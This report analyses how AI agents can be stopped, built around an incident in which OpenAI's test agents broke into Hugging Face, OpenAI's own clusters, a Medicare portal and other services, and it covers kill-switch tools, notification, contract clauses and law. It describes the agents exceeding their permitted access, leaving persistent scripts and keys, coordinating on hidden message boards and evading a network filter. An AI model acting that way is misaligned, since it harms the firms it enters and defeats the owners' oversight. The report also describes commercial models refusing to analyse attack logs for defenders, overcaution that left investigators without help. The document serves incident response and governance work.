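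| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Hugging Face, still only on its own systems |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | OpenAI, which doesn't yet know of the link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies find that they are investigating the same incident | OpenAI for the agents, Hugging Face for its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | The same |
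| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining versions of the main model | OpenAI |

It isn't clear what ended the attack on 13 July. According to a timeline by Fortune (2026), the models ended it, while OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team and its own agents with detecting and stopping the activity.

Either way, the agents kept running. Between 13 and 19 July they turned to OpenAI's own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared cache, and used them to regain administrator access to the company's package server. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have removed the keys and code, so the owner has to look for what agents leave behind as well as for running programs.

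OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact before either understood why it mattered. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. On 20 July OpenAI wrote again about Hugging Face credentials it had found among the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The companies then compared their findings and saw that the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the storage account the agents had used also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

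That was seven days after the last recorded action and eleven after the first. The case should have been easy to trace. OpenAI owned the agents, had built their models and ran the test on its own infrastructure, so one call to the right person there could have reached the owner, the model provider and the host. If a small company runs an agent on a rented machine with another firm's model, tracing it may require three separate enquiries.

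OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to the message board, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the package server, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests.

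For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default for an owner, because pausing a test usually does little harm. It wouldn't help if staff wrongly concluded that the activity was harmless, or if no alert arrived. OpenAI believes its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate after improving the monitor with the incident in mind.

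Stopping all of the agents' activity took longer than stopping the test. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model and related models. Six days later they found one more saved version in light use. The owner had complete authority over its agents and still needed ten days from the alert to find every running version, so an outsider probably could not confirm a complete stop.

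### From the agent to its owner

An affected firm first has to work out which events belong together. The agents had worked from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and Hugging Face sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. It used AI to read the logs and estimates that this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused the material because it contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. A firm without such a model ready would lose time at this step.

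The addresses in a log may lead to the wrong company. OpenAI's agents sent some of their traffic through an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open without a login. They also stored files in an account belonging to a user of another service. If Hugging Face had traced the traffic to Modal's customer, it would have found another victim. Contacting that customer would still have been worthwhile because it could have cut off that route, but the agents would have needed only another open machine to continue.

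Even a valid login can identify the wrong person. The agents found credentials belonging to real Hugging Face users, so anyone who checked the account would have seen the name of someone who had nothing to do with the attack.

The identity binding that Chan and colleagues propose would make it much faster to find an agent's owner. If each request to the warehouse carried a digital signature that a registry linked to the agent's owner, the warehouse firm could look up the signature and telephone the hardware seller. Without a signature, the firm has only an internet address, whose public registration usually names a network operator. The operator knows which customer had the address at the time, but that customer may be a reseller with customers of its own. Each company has reasons not to give a customer's name to a stranger, and some will wait for a court order. If four companies in the chain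 each take a day to answer, the enquiry takes four days, almost as long as the recorded attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about four and a half days.

A hostile owner won't sign its agent's requests, so signatures mainly help trace accidents and careless owners. They also let a service refuse unsigned agents from the start. The warehouse firm could, for example, let anyone ask about stock but accept reservations only from agents with a verified owner. It would lose some honest customers whose agents don't sign requests yet. An agent that pretends to be a person using a browser might still get through.

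### Reaching the model provider and the host

If the owner doesn't answer, the affected firm can turn to the company that provides the agent's model. The provider can close the account once someone identifies it. Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the model behind the attack was hosted or open-weight, so it didn't know whether any provider could help.

A victim in this position could send several providers the exact text of a distinctive command and the time it arrived. A provider that keeps logs could search them for the command and find the account that generated it. But some business customers pay for services that keep no logs, and a provider may find no match if ordinary software changed the text before sending it.

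The provider also has to decide whether to believe the complaint. Attack commands in an account's records are weak evidence, since an investigator's account may contain the same commands. The filters that blocked Hugging Face's analysis wrongly classified such commands as an attack. A provider that closed every account with matching text could cut off the victim along with the attacker.

Cutting off the model also leaves ordinary programs running. OpenAI's agents placed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and carried them out without needing a model. If OpenAI had stopped the agents, no new commands would have appeared, but until Hugging Face removed the script, it could still have carried out any that were already waiting.

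The computing host can switch off the machine, which stops everything running on it, including such scripts. The host usually can't see what the agent was doing, because the traffic is encrypted. Switching off the machine may also destroy evidence that would identify other copies, unless the host first saves the machine's memory and disk. If the agent runs on several hosts, the affected firm has to persuade each one to act.

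### When the owner finds out first

Sometimes the affected party can't start this chain because it doesn't know anything has happened. OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after discovering it.

An operator that hasn't noticed an intrusion needs such a notice before it can check whether a login still works, whether anyone has altered a record, or whether an agent has left a program behind. Most of the delay at the portal came before OpenAI discovered the intrusion, so a strict deadline for notices would have shortened only the time after that. Better logs of where agents go would have helped OpenAI discover it sooner.

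OpenAI later reported that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. The models used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the other two. OpenAI promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly.

General incident guidance covers part of this problem. NIST, the US standards institute, revised its incident response guide in April 2025, and the framework behind the guide lists affected customers, business partners, law enforcement and regulators as examples of whom to notify. In their 2023 guidelines on secure AI development, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA told developers to plan for incidents and to give customers and users good audit logs. But a warehouse that a stranger's agent has entered may not be a customer, business partner or user of the agent's owner. The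 owner's plan therefore needs to include every organisation whose systems the agent touched, even those with which the owner has no contract.

An owner can send the notice before it has a full explanation, because a list of times, accounts and addresses is enough for the recipient to search its logs and revoke access. Owners may hesitate because an early notice can turn out to be wrong, or reveal a flaw that nobody has repaired yet. But they can send the details of the flaw later. A false alarm takes the recipient a few hours to check, while delaying a correct notice may leave an intruder's login working for weeks.

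### What current stop tools reach

Several companies now sell or use tools they call kill switches for agents. All the tools described here stop agents that the organisation using the tool owns or administers.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* announced a central system that tracks AI work across the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d'IA* explains that each experiment gets an identification number, which accompanies every request to a model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room before it answers. When an engineer or an automatic monitor stops the experiment, all further requests with that number fail, while other experiments continue. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent permissions.

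If Control Room fails, OpenAI's research models stop answering. This is the safer way to fail, but it means a fault in one system can halt all the research connected to it.

Control Room doesn't rely on the experiment's code to stop itself, so it avoids a weakness that Khan found in agent frameworks, where a cancelled run could continue on another thread. But as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the underlying process may keep running without the model. A script like the one on Hugging Face's servers could check for commands seven more times in 35 seconds, and would keep checking afterwards.

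The 35 seconds also start only after someone has decided to stop the agent. In September, an agent in training evaded OpenAI's network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Clubic reports that staff had an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to cut off the run. Control Room should shorten the technical part of such a delay. If responders use the full half hour OpenAI allows for assessing an alert, the 35 seconds are about 2% of the total wait.

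CIOL says Control Room is already deployed across OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to Clubic, it covered all experiments on the most advanced models at the time of the announcement, and OpenAI planned to add the rest within days. ChatGPT and OpenAI's commercial API have separate stop mechanisms. Neither outlet found independent tests, so the 35-second figure is OpenAI's own. The stop order has to come from inside OpenAI, so Hugging Face couldn't have given it even if the system had existed in July.

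CrowdStrike, a security company that helped OpenAI respond to the July incident, introduced a commercial product called AI Kill Switch on 3 November. CrowdStrike (2026) describes it as quick control over access to AI models and a foundation for wider containment. According to the company's press release, an administrator can also terminate a running agent, keep it from restarting and cut its network access, though termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a checkpoint between a company's agents and their models, and the endpoint is the computer on which an agent runs. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) likewise reports that the product can block model access through a gateway, while controls on endpoints, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers are still in development.

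In the server order, the buyer could use this switch on its purchasing agent and the seller could use one on its sales agent, but the warehouse firm couldn't use it on either. The switch would have done little for Hugging Face, because the agents called their models at OpenAI without going through a gateway that Hugging Face controlled. The endpoint version might eventually remove a stranger's script from a company's own server, much as security software has long removed malware.

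TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar products. Straiker's product can suspend a single agent or revoke its access to particular tools, and Trust3 AI's can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga says the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, in time, and proving afterwards what it did. The July attack supports his first point, since OpenAI could have shut down its agents at any time during it. CrowdStrike's announcement gives no test results or figures for how quickly its product stops an agent.

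### A stop that outsiders can use

A standing contact at every large developer and host would be a modest improvement. Internet standards already include similar conventions. A 1997 standard reserves the "abuse" mailbox at a domain for complaints, and a 2022 standard gives websites a fixed place to publish a security contact. An agent's registry entry could include a phone number that somebody answers at night and on weekends, since the intruders at Hugging Face moved through its clusters over a weekend.

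A contact is useful only to someone who knows which company to call. A shared service that passed reports to all the large developers would avoid that problem. If Hugging Face had sent its list of hostnames through such a service on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server that day, four days before the companies made the connection. But the developers would have to trust the service with details of attacks on their competitors and customers.

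The cost of staff to check reports is another difficulty. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports a day, of which five are genuine, and each takes ten minutes to check. That is about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Reports with a time, an address and a log extract are quicker to check, so the contact could require these details. A small firm with no lawyer or security team could still provide them.

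A remote stop that outsiders could operate would be faster but much easier to abuse. A rival could halt the buyer's purchasing agent just before an offer expires. Perez's case of the stranger who copied an owner's display name shows how easily this can happen when an agent accepts a stop from anyone who appears to be authorized.

The agents on OpenAI's message board also handled such messages badly. When one agent asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, some decided to wait for its permission. Another agent had paused, with good reason, because it doubted that it had authority to run code at Hugging Face, but it went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO". One group complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. None of these messages included proof that the sender had authority. A remote stop needs to act on the software around the model, and that software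 has to check who sent the request.

A stop request could be limited to the requester's own systems, as network operators already do. Under a 2016 internet standard, a network flooded with traffic can ask a neighbouring network to discard everything addressed to it. The neighbour should obey only for addresses that the requester is entitled to announce, so a false request is of little use against anyone else.

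The warehouse firm could have a similar right to ask an agent's owner to keep its agents away from the firm's systems. The firm could prove its identity by publishing a code from the owner on its website, much as website operators prove control of a domain to get a security certificate. The owner's gateway would then block connections to that site. The agent could continue its other work, so the owner would lose little if the request was a mistake.

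This wouldn't have been enough at Hugging Face, because some of the agents' traffic went through other companies' machines. Somebody who has taken over the victim's website could also publish the code and ask for the block to be lifted, so lifting it should require stronger proof, such as a call to a contact that the firm registered beforehand. A seller could also misuse the right by blocking the buyer's agent just as it tries to cancel an order. Cancellations and security notices need a channel that the block leaves open.

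Ending an agent's work everywhere is a bigger step, so an outsider should have to persuade a person at the owner, provider or host to do it. A short automatic pause might be acceptable while that person decides. Under the cost model from earlier, if the owner loses 1 from the pause and the victim would lose 99 from a real attack, pausing on request is worthwhile when more than one request in a hundred is genuine. Anyone who can send false requests for free can push the share of genuine requests below that level. Requiring a deposit or a verified identity would discourage abuse, but a victim whose systems are down may not be able to provide either quickly.

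### Agents that nobody can recall

All these arrangements work only if someone other than the owner can interrupt the agent. That condition fails when the agent runs an open-weight model on its owner's hardware. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with enough computing power can copy them and run the model without contacting the developer again.

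Control Room works because a hosted model needs permission for each answer, so it can't stop a downloaded model, which needs none. The developer of a downloaded model can withdraw the licence and remove the file from public websites, but existing copies still work. The developer could train the model to halt when it receives a secret phrase, but the agent's owner could filter out the phrase or retrain the model. The owner also hosts the agent, so the affected firm has no separate provider or cloud company to ask to stop it.

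OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. Affected firms would then rely more on the providers whose services an agent needs. An internet provider can disconnect the agent, a bank can refuse its payments, and each online service can reject its logins. If enough of them act, the agent may be unable to do much harm even if its program is still running. However, the owner can move a copy to another connection, and the police can seize a machine only if they can find it and have jurisdiction there.

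Hugging Face's own defence also depended on running a model, GLM-5.2, that nobody else could switch off. This let it continue its investigation when the commercial models refused to process the attack logs. If a recall could disable every copy of a model, an attacker or a cautious provider could have used one to interrupt that work.

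## What law and contracts allow

The buyer may still owe the seller for 20 servers after shutting down its purchasing agent. What it owes depends on the law of agency, its contract with the seller and, if the agent works on another firm's website, that firm's right to keep the agent out. Governments can also impose stops, though so far they have aimed them mainly at the companies that build and run AI systems.

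### When an owner ends its agent's authority

Agency law developed around people who act for others, such as a purchasing manager (the agent) who signs orders for a company (the principal). Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, a principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, even if it promised not to. The principal may owe damages for breaking the promise, but the authority still ends.

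This ends the agent's actual authority, meaning what the principal has told the agent it may do. The agent may still have apparent authority, which lasts while a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent can act for the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an English case from 1879, *Drew v Nunn*, in which a man had led a tradesman to believe that his wife could buy on his credit. Her actual authority ended when the man later became insane, but the tradesman did not know this and kept supplying her. The court made the husband pay.

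Suppose the server buyer's purchasing agent is a human employee. The company revokes her authority at 10:00 and tells her so. At 10:10 she agrees to buy the servers, and at 10:20 the company's notice reaches the seller. Her actual authority ended at 10:00, but at 10:10 the seller still had good reason to believe she had authority, because the company had registered her on the marketplace and hadn't said anything since. The deal binds the company. The notice prevents her from making another deal with this seller but doesn't undo the first one.

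Small changes in the facts can reverse the result:

| Change in the facts | Does the deal bind the company? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The seller checked her credential at 10:09 and learned that it was no longer valid | No | The seller had no reasonable belief in her authority |
| The seller relied on a check from 9:55, though it had agreed to make a new one before each deal | Probably not | Relying on the old check was hardly reasonable |
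| At 10:00 the company only lowered her spending limit to $10,000 | Yes | The seller couldn't see the limit |
| The notice entered the seller's system at 10:05, but nobody read it until 10:20 | Probably not | The seller had received it before the deal |
| She was still negotiating at 10:10 and accepted at 10:25 | No | The notice came first |

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a message generally counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if no person knows it is there. This helps an owner dealing with an agent that works all night. It also means that a seller can't safely leave stop notices in a mailbox that its software ignores.

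An employee who exceeds her authority may have to compensate her employer, and sometimes the other party too. An AI purchasing agent can't pay compensation, so the buyer bears the loss unless the software's maker has agreed to cover it.

### Whether software can be an agent in law

The Restatement's comments treat a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so it can be neither a principal nor an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* also concludes that an AI agent is not an agent in law. On this view, apparent authority applies only by analogy, and the message accepting the deal at 10:10 is the buyer's own, like a letter from its office printer.

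For the server order, the choice of theory usually doesn't change the result. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets two programs form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did, and a court would look at what the seller could reasonably take the message to mean. The choice matters more when an agent does something odd. If an employee who buys office supplies orders a yacht, the dealer can't easily claim that she seemed to have authority, but if a program places the order, the dealer can argue that it came from the buyer's own system. The buyer then has to rely on the law of mistake rather than on a lack of authority.

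In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look for engineering that avoids them. They reject the proposal by some scholars to treat software agents much as the law treats human ones. A human agent obeys a limit partly for fear of being sued or dismissed, whereas a program can act on an outside service only through the interface the service offers. If a seller's interface refuses orders above $10,000 from a particular buyer, that buyer's agent needs no incentive to stay within the limit. Desai and Riedl would also train agents to respect a duty of loyalty, which they find missing from current work on aligning AI with human values. They would have agents explain an action before taking it so that the user can prevent it.

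These are good ways to avoid the deal at 10:10, but once the deal exists, a court still needs a rule for deciding who pays for it.

Courts have so far looked for a person or company behind the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a Canadian tribunal's 2024 decision in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, also from 2024, a US court let a claim proceed on the theory that the company that supplied AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent.

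Delegation is harder to fit into either theory. A human agent generally needs the principal's permission to delegate authority, because the principal chose that person for their judgement. *Law at the Speed of AI* concludes that this rule doesn't govern an AI agent that creates sub-agents, but that the reason for it may apply even more strongly, since an AI agent can create more sub-agents than any principal could review. An owner that wants the rule to apply has to write it into the agent's permissions and its contracts.

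### A kill switch in the contract

The "legal kill switch" in *Law at the Speed of AI* is meant to shorten the gap between 10:00 and 10:20. It is part of a design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A register would link each agent to a legally responsible person or company. The owners' contracts would pair ordinary legal text with clauses that software can apply, and a checkpoint at each firm would test every act against those clauses before it happened.

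In the server order, the seller's checkpoint would reject the deal if the buyer's revocation arrived before 10:10 or if the agent's credential had expired by then. The contract could provide that a revocation counts as notice once the register records it, and specify who pays for any deal made before then. Because the system updates the register after sending the revocation, there would still be a short gap between sending a revocation and its counting as notice.

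The triggers for revoking an agent's authority include an owner's instruction, a breach of contract, a binding decision by an authority, a change in the owner's legal status and an agent's copying itself without registration. If the contract gives a party time to correct a breach, the system waits until that time has passed before revoking anything. With a 24-hour correction period, a misbehaving agent could keep its authority for another day, so the contract should exempt emergencies.

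AULA can also narrow an agent's authority when a complete stop would cost too much. If monitoring software cuts the purchasing agent's limit to $10,000 after the buyer has promised to pay $18,000, the cut may put the buyer in breach. The paper proposes that both owners agree in advance how far the software may narrow an agent's authority.

The design assumes that both owners have registered their agents, run compatible checkpoints and send their dealings through those checkpoints. A counterparty outside the system never receives the revocation, and according to the paper, legislators would have to decide whether an entry in the register gives notice to outsiders. The warehouse firm would therefore need its own contract under the scheme. An open-weight model copied to a private machine is also beyond the scheme's control, though firms that admit only registered agents could refuse to deal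 with the copy. The simulations that would measure AULA's effect have not yet been run.

The notice clause is the most useful part and needs very little of the rest. Two firms could agree today that an agent's authority ends as soon as a message arrives at a particular address.

### Suspension clauses and who pays for them

Model providers and platforms write suspension powers into their contracts, mostly for their own protection. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms let the company suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that someone is attacking the service or that the customer is breaking its usage rules, or if the law forbids it to provide the service. The company promises reasonable efforts to give notice and restore access, but it accepts no liability for the customer's losses during the suspension.

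Merchants who sell in Amazon's store are bound by its Business Solutions Agreement. In 2025, this contract let Amazon suspend a merchant immediately if Amazon's controls indicated possible fraud or possible harm to customers, other sellers or Amazon's legitimate interests. Merchants normally had seven days to correct other serious breaches.

Under terms like these, the loss from a mistaken suspension falls on the customer and sometimes on the customer's counterparty. Suppose the provider of the buyer's model suspends the buyer's account for six hours on the day of delivery. The lorry arrives, nobody confirms where to unload, and the seller pays $400 for a second trip. The buyer probably owes the seller the $400, because the buyer was responsible for giving delivery instructions. It can't recover the money from the provider, whose terms exclude the loss.

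A force majeure clause excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing. Such a clause might help the buyer if a government order withdrew the model from everyone, but the seller could still argue that an employee could have telephoned instead.

**When pausing an agent is a breach.** A buyer who pauses its agent is in breach if something the buyer owes falls due during the pause and nobody does it. The pause isn't a breach in itself, since an employee can still do what the buyer owes. If the pause also makes clear that the buyer won't perform at all, the seller can usually treat the contract as over and claim damages.

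Sales law sometimes lets a party suspend performance even if the contract has no clause allowing it. Under section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly all US states, a party with reasonable grounds to doubt the other's performance can demand assurance in writing. Until the assurance arrives, it may suspend its own performance if that is commercially reasonable, except for anything the other side has already paid for. If the other side doesn't provide assurance within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, it has repudiated the contract.

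If the seller's agent changed the delivery terms twice in a minute, the buyer could use this rule to hold back payment but not to halt the seller's agent. The seller's one power over a third party is to order the carrier or warehouse to stop delivery if it discovers that the buyer is insolvent.

A platform that reverses completed trades can also break its contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020), a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led a trading firm's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. Under its terms, completed trades were irreversible, so the court held Quoine liable to the trading firm.

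Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the traders on the other side had bought by mistake. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the court looked at what the trading firm's programmer knew. It found that he hadn't known of any such mistake or tried to exploit one. This approach works less well for an agent built on a language model, because its programmer can't predict what it will agree to.

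The law of mistake wouldn't help the server buyer much either, because the seller had no reason to suspect that 20 should have been 12. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual escape the effects of some errors made while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave no chance to correct them. This protection doesn't cover dealings between two programs.

**A balanced clause.** The owners can do better by agreeing on the effects of a stop beforehand. For the server order, a clause could read roughly like this:

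1. Either owner may pause the order once, for up to four hours, by sending a message to the other's stop address. The pause begins when the message arrives, whether or not anyone reads it.
2. The recipient must keep its agent from taking new steps on this order and must pass the pause on to its subcontractors. It doesn't have to undo finished steps.
3. Every deadline between the two owners moves by the length of the pause. Existing debts and duties of confidentiality continue.
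4. The sender must state a reason from an agreed list and make an employee available by telephone within the hour.
5. The sender pays the recipient's documented costs of waiting, up to $500, unless the recipient's agent caused the problem.
6. An honest pause under this clause is not a breach. A pause made to renegotiate the price is.
7. When the pause ends, the order resumes. Either owner may ask the marketplace for a longer pause if it has evidence of fraud, an intrusion or a safety defect.
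8. A notice that an agent has lost its authority takes effect on arrival. Deals the agent made before then still bind its owner.

The buyer who notices the wrong quantity at 11:06 could use this clause to hold the order until 15:06. The pause would entitle the buyer to have the seller's agent stop, which none of the provider's or platform's terms do. It wouldn't entitle the buyer to take only 12 servers, and the seller might charge for agreeing to the smaller order. The second point would also fail if the seller had promised the warehouse firm something incompatible, so the seller needs a matching clause in its contract with that firm.

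### The right to exclude: Amazon v. Perplexity

A firm may want to block an agent even when the agent's user wants it to have access. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity has tested whether US computer-crime law supports such a block. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase.

In a letter to Perplexity dated 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded under its Conditions of Use that AI agents act openly in its store. It accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet assistant as Google's Chrome browser. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

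Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains a precedent that helped Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised access.

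On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found the users' permission didn't matter because Amazon had refused to give its own. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold the following week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

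On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction, for reasons set out in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The CFAA applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the court wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." On the facts before it, the court concluded that the customer using the tool accessed Amazon and Perplexity did not. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

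The court didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort, and in a footnote it left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms for users. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

On 21 September, Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied instead on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The judge dismissed part of that complaint, but *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads could proceed. The case continues in the district court, and no court has made a final ruling on whether Amazon can make Perplexity stop.

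**Blocking without a court.** Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, from its store the evening before it filed the new complaint. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin reports that Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the assistant can't see passwords or payment details, because they go into secure storage.

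Amazon needed no injunction to block Perplexity's agent. The Ninth Circuit's ruling restricts what Amazon can demand of Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to serve anyone's agent. In Hohfeld's terms, Amazon has a liberty to block the agent, but whether it has a claim that the agent's maker keep the agent away is still in dispute. That claim matters most when an agent is hard to recognise, because blocking it then depends on its maker labelling it honestly.

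If the customer is the one who accesses the store, the customer also bears more of the legal risk. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue users. He thinks websites need some power to keep out hostile traffic but tend to claim too much power, and that people would run large risks if they had to check every site's terms before sending an agent there.

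The marketplace in the server order could likewise refuse to admit the buyer's agent, or close the buyer's account if its terms allow that. But an order the seller had already accepted would still stand.

### What governments require and can order

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it through "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

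The duty applies to the provider, which builds the system, and to the deployer, which has to assign competent people to oversee it. The duty covers only the uses and products that the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses a person's credit. An agent that buys servers isn't normally classed as high-risk.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

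Article 14 doesn't let a counterparty press the stop button or demand that the deployer press it. Under Article 85, any person or company with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can investigate and require corrective action if it finds a risk. A seller worried about a buyer's high-risk system could complain this way, but the authority would decide whether to stop the system.

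Article 36 of the EU's Data Act covers smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, when they are used to execute an agreement to share data. The vendor must provide for "safe termination and interruption", including a way to end the continued execution of transactions. If the buyer's agent bought a data feed and a smart contract released the data each hour, this rule would require a way to halt the releases, but it wouldn't apply to the servers.

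Article 36 doesn't specify which party may use the stop mechanism, so a vendor could comply by providing one that only the data seller can use. The article has applied since September 2025. The European Commission proposed deleting it in November 2025, but it remains in force unless the deletion becomes law.

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the **AI Kill Switch Act** on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation. It has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

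The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in its 13 July text, covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million. Companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", such as unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. An incident can also qualify without any damage, for example if a lawful instruction to shut the system down is sabotaged or the system hides its actions from a monitor.

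A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

In the server order, the bill would probably cover the provider of the buyer's model but not the buyer, which only uses the model. A wrong quantity is far below the thresholds. If a shutdown order did stop the model, the provider would have to notify the model's operators and users as far as practicable. The seller would receive no notice unless it used the same model, even though the shutdown might stop its deal halfway.

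The bill covers companies that provide a system through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, so it may not cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights for people to run themselves. When updating the definitions each year, the Secretary would have to consider how developers release weights, but a wider definition wouldn't enable a developer to switch off copies it doesn't host.

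A state can also sue after harm has occurred. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about safety. Because the state is the plaintiff, the firms whose systems the agents entered don't control the case.

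### What a counterparty can demand

The two EU provisions and the US bill place duties on developers, vendors and deployers, and any power to order a stop belongs to a public authority. None of them gives a counterparty the right to have the other side's agent stopped. That is understandable in laws about dangerous systems, because letting every dissatisfied seller halt a buyer's agent would invite the abuses that make a unilateral stop risky. Without that right, a counterparty has to rely on private law for ordinary commercial harm.

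A contract can give a counterparty a right of its own, as the clause for the server order does. Without such a right, the counterparty can suspend its own performance where sales law allows, refuse further dealings, or ask a court to order the other owner to stop. A US court deciding on a preliminary injunction considers whether the applicant is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. Money can repair the loss from buying 20 servers instead of 12, so the buyer would probably fail. A firm would have a better case if an agent were passing on its trade secrets.

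Courts can issue emergency orders within days, sometimes hours, but contested orders take longer. Amazon waited about four months for its injunction and then lost it on appeal. Amazon knew whom to sue, but the warehouse firm that finds an unknown agent reserving its stock would first have to identify the agent's owner, with whom it has no contract.
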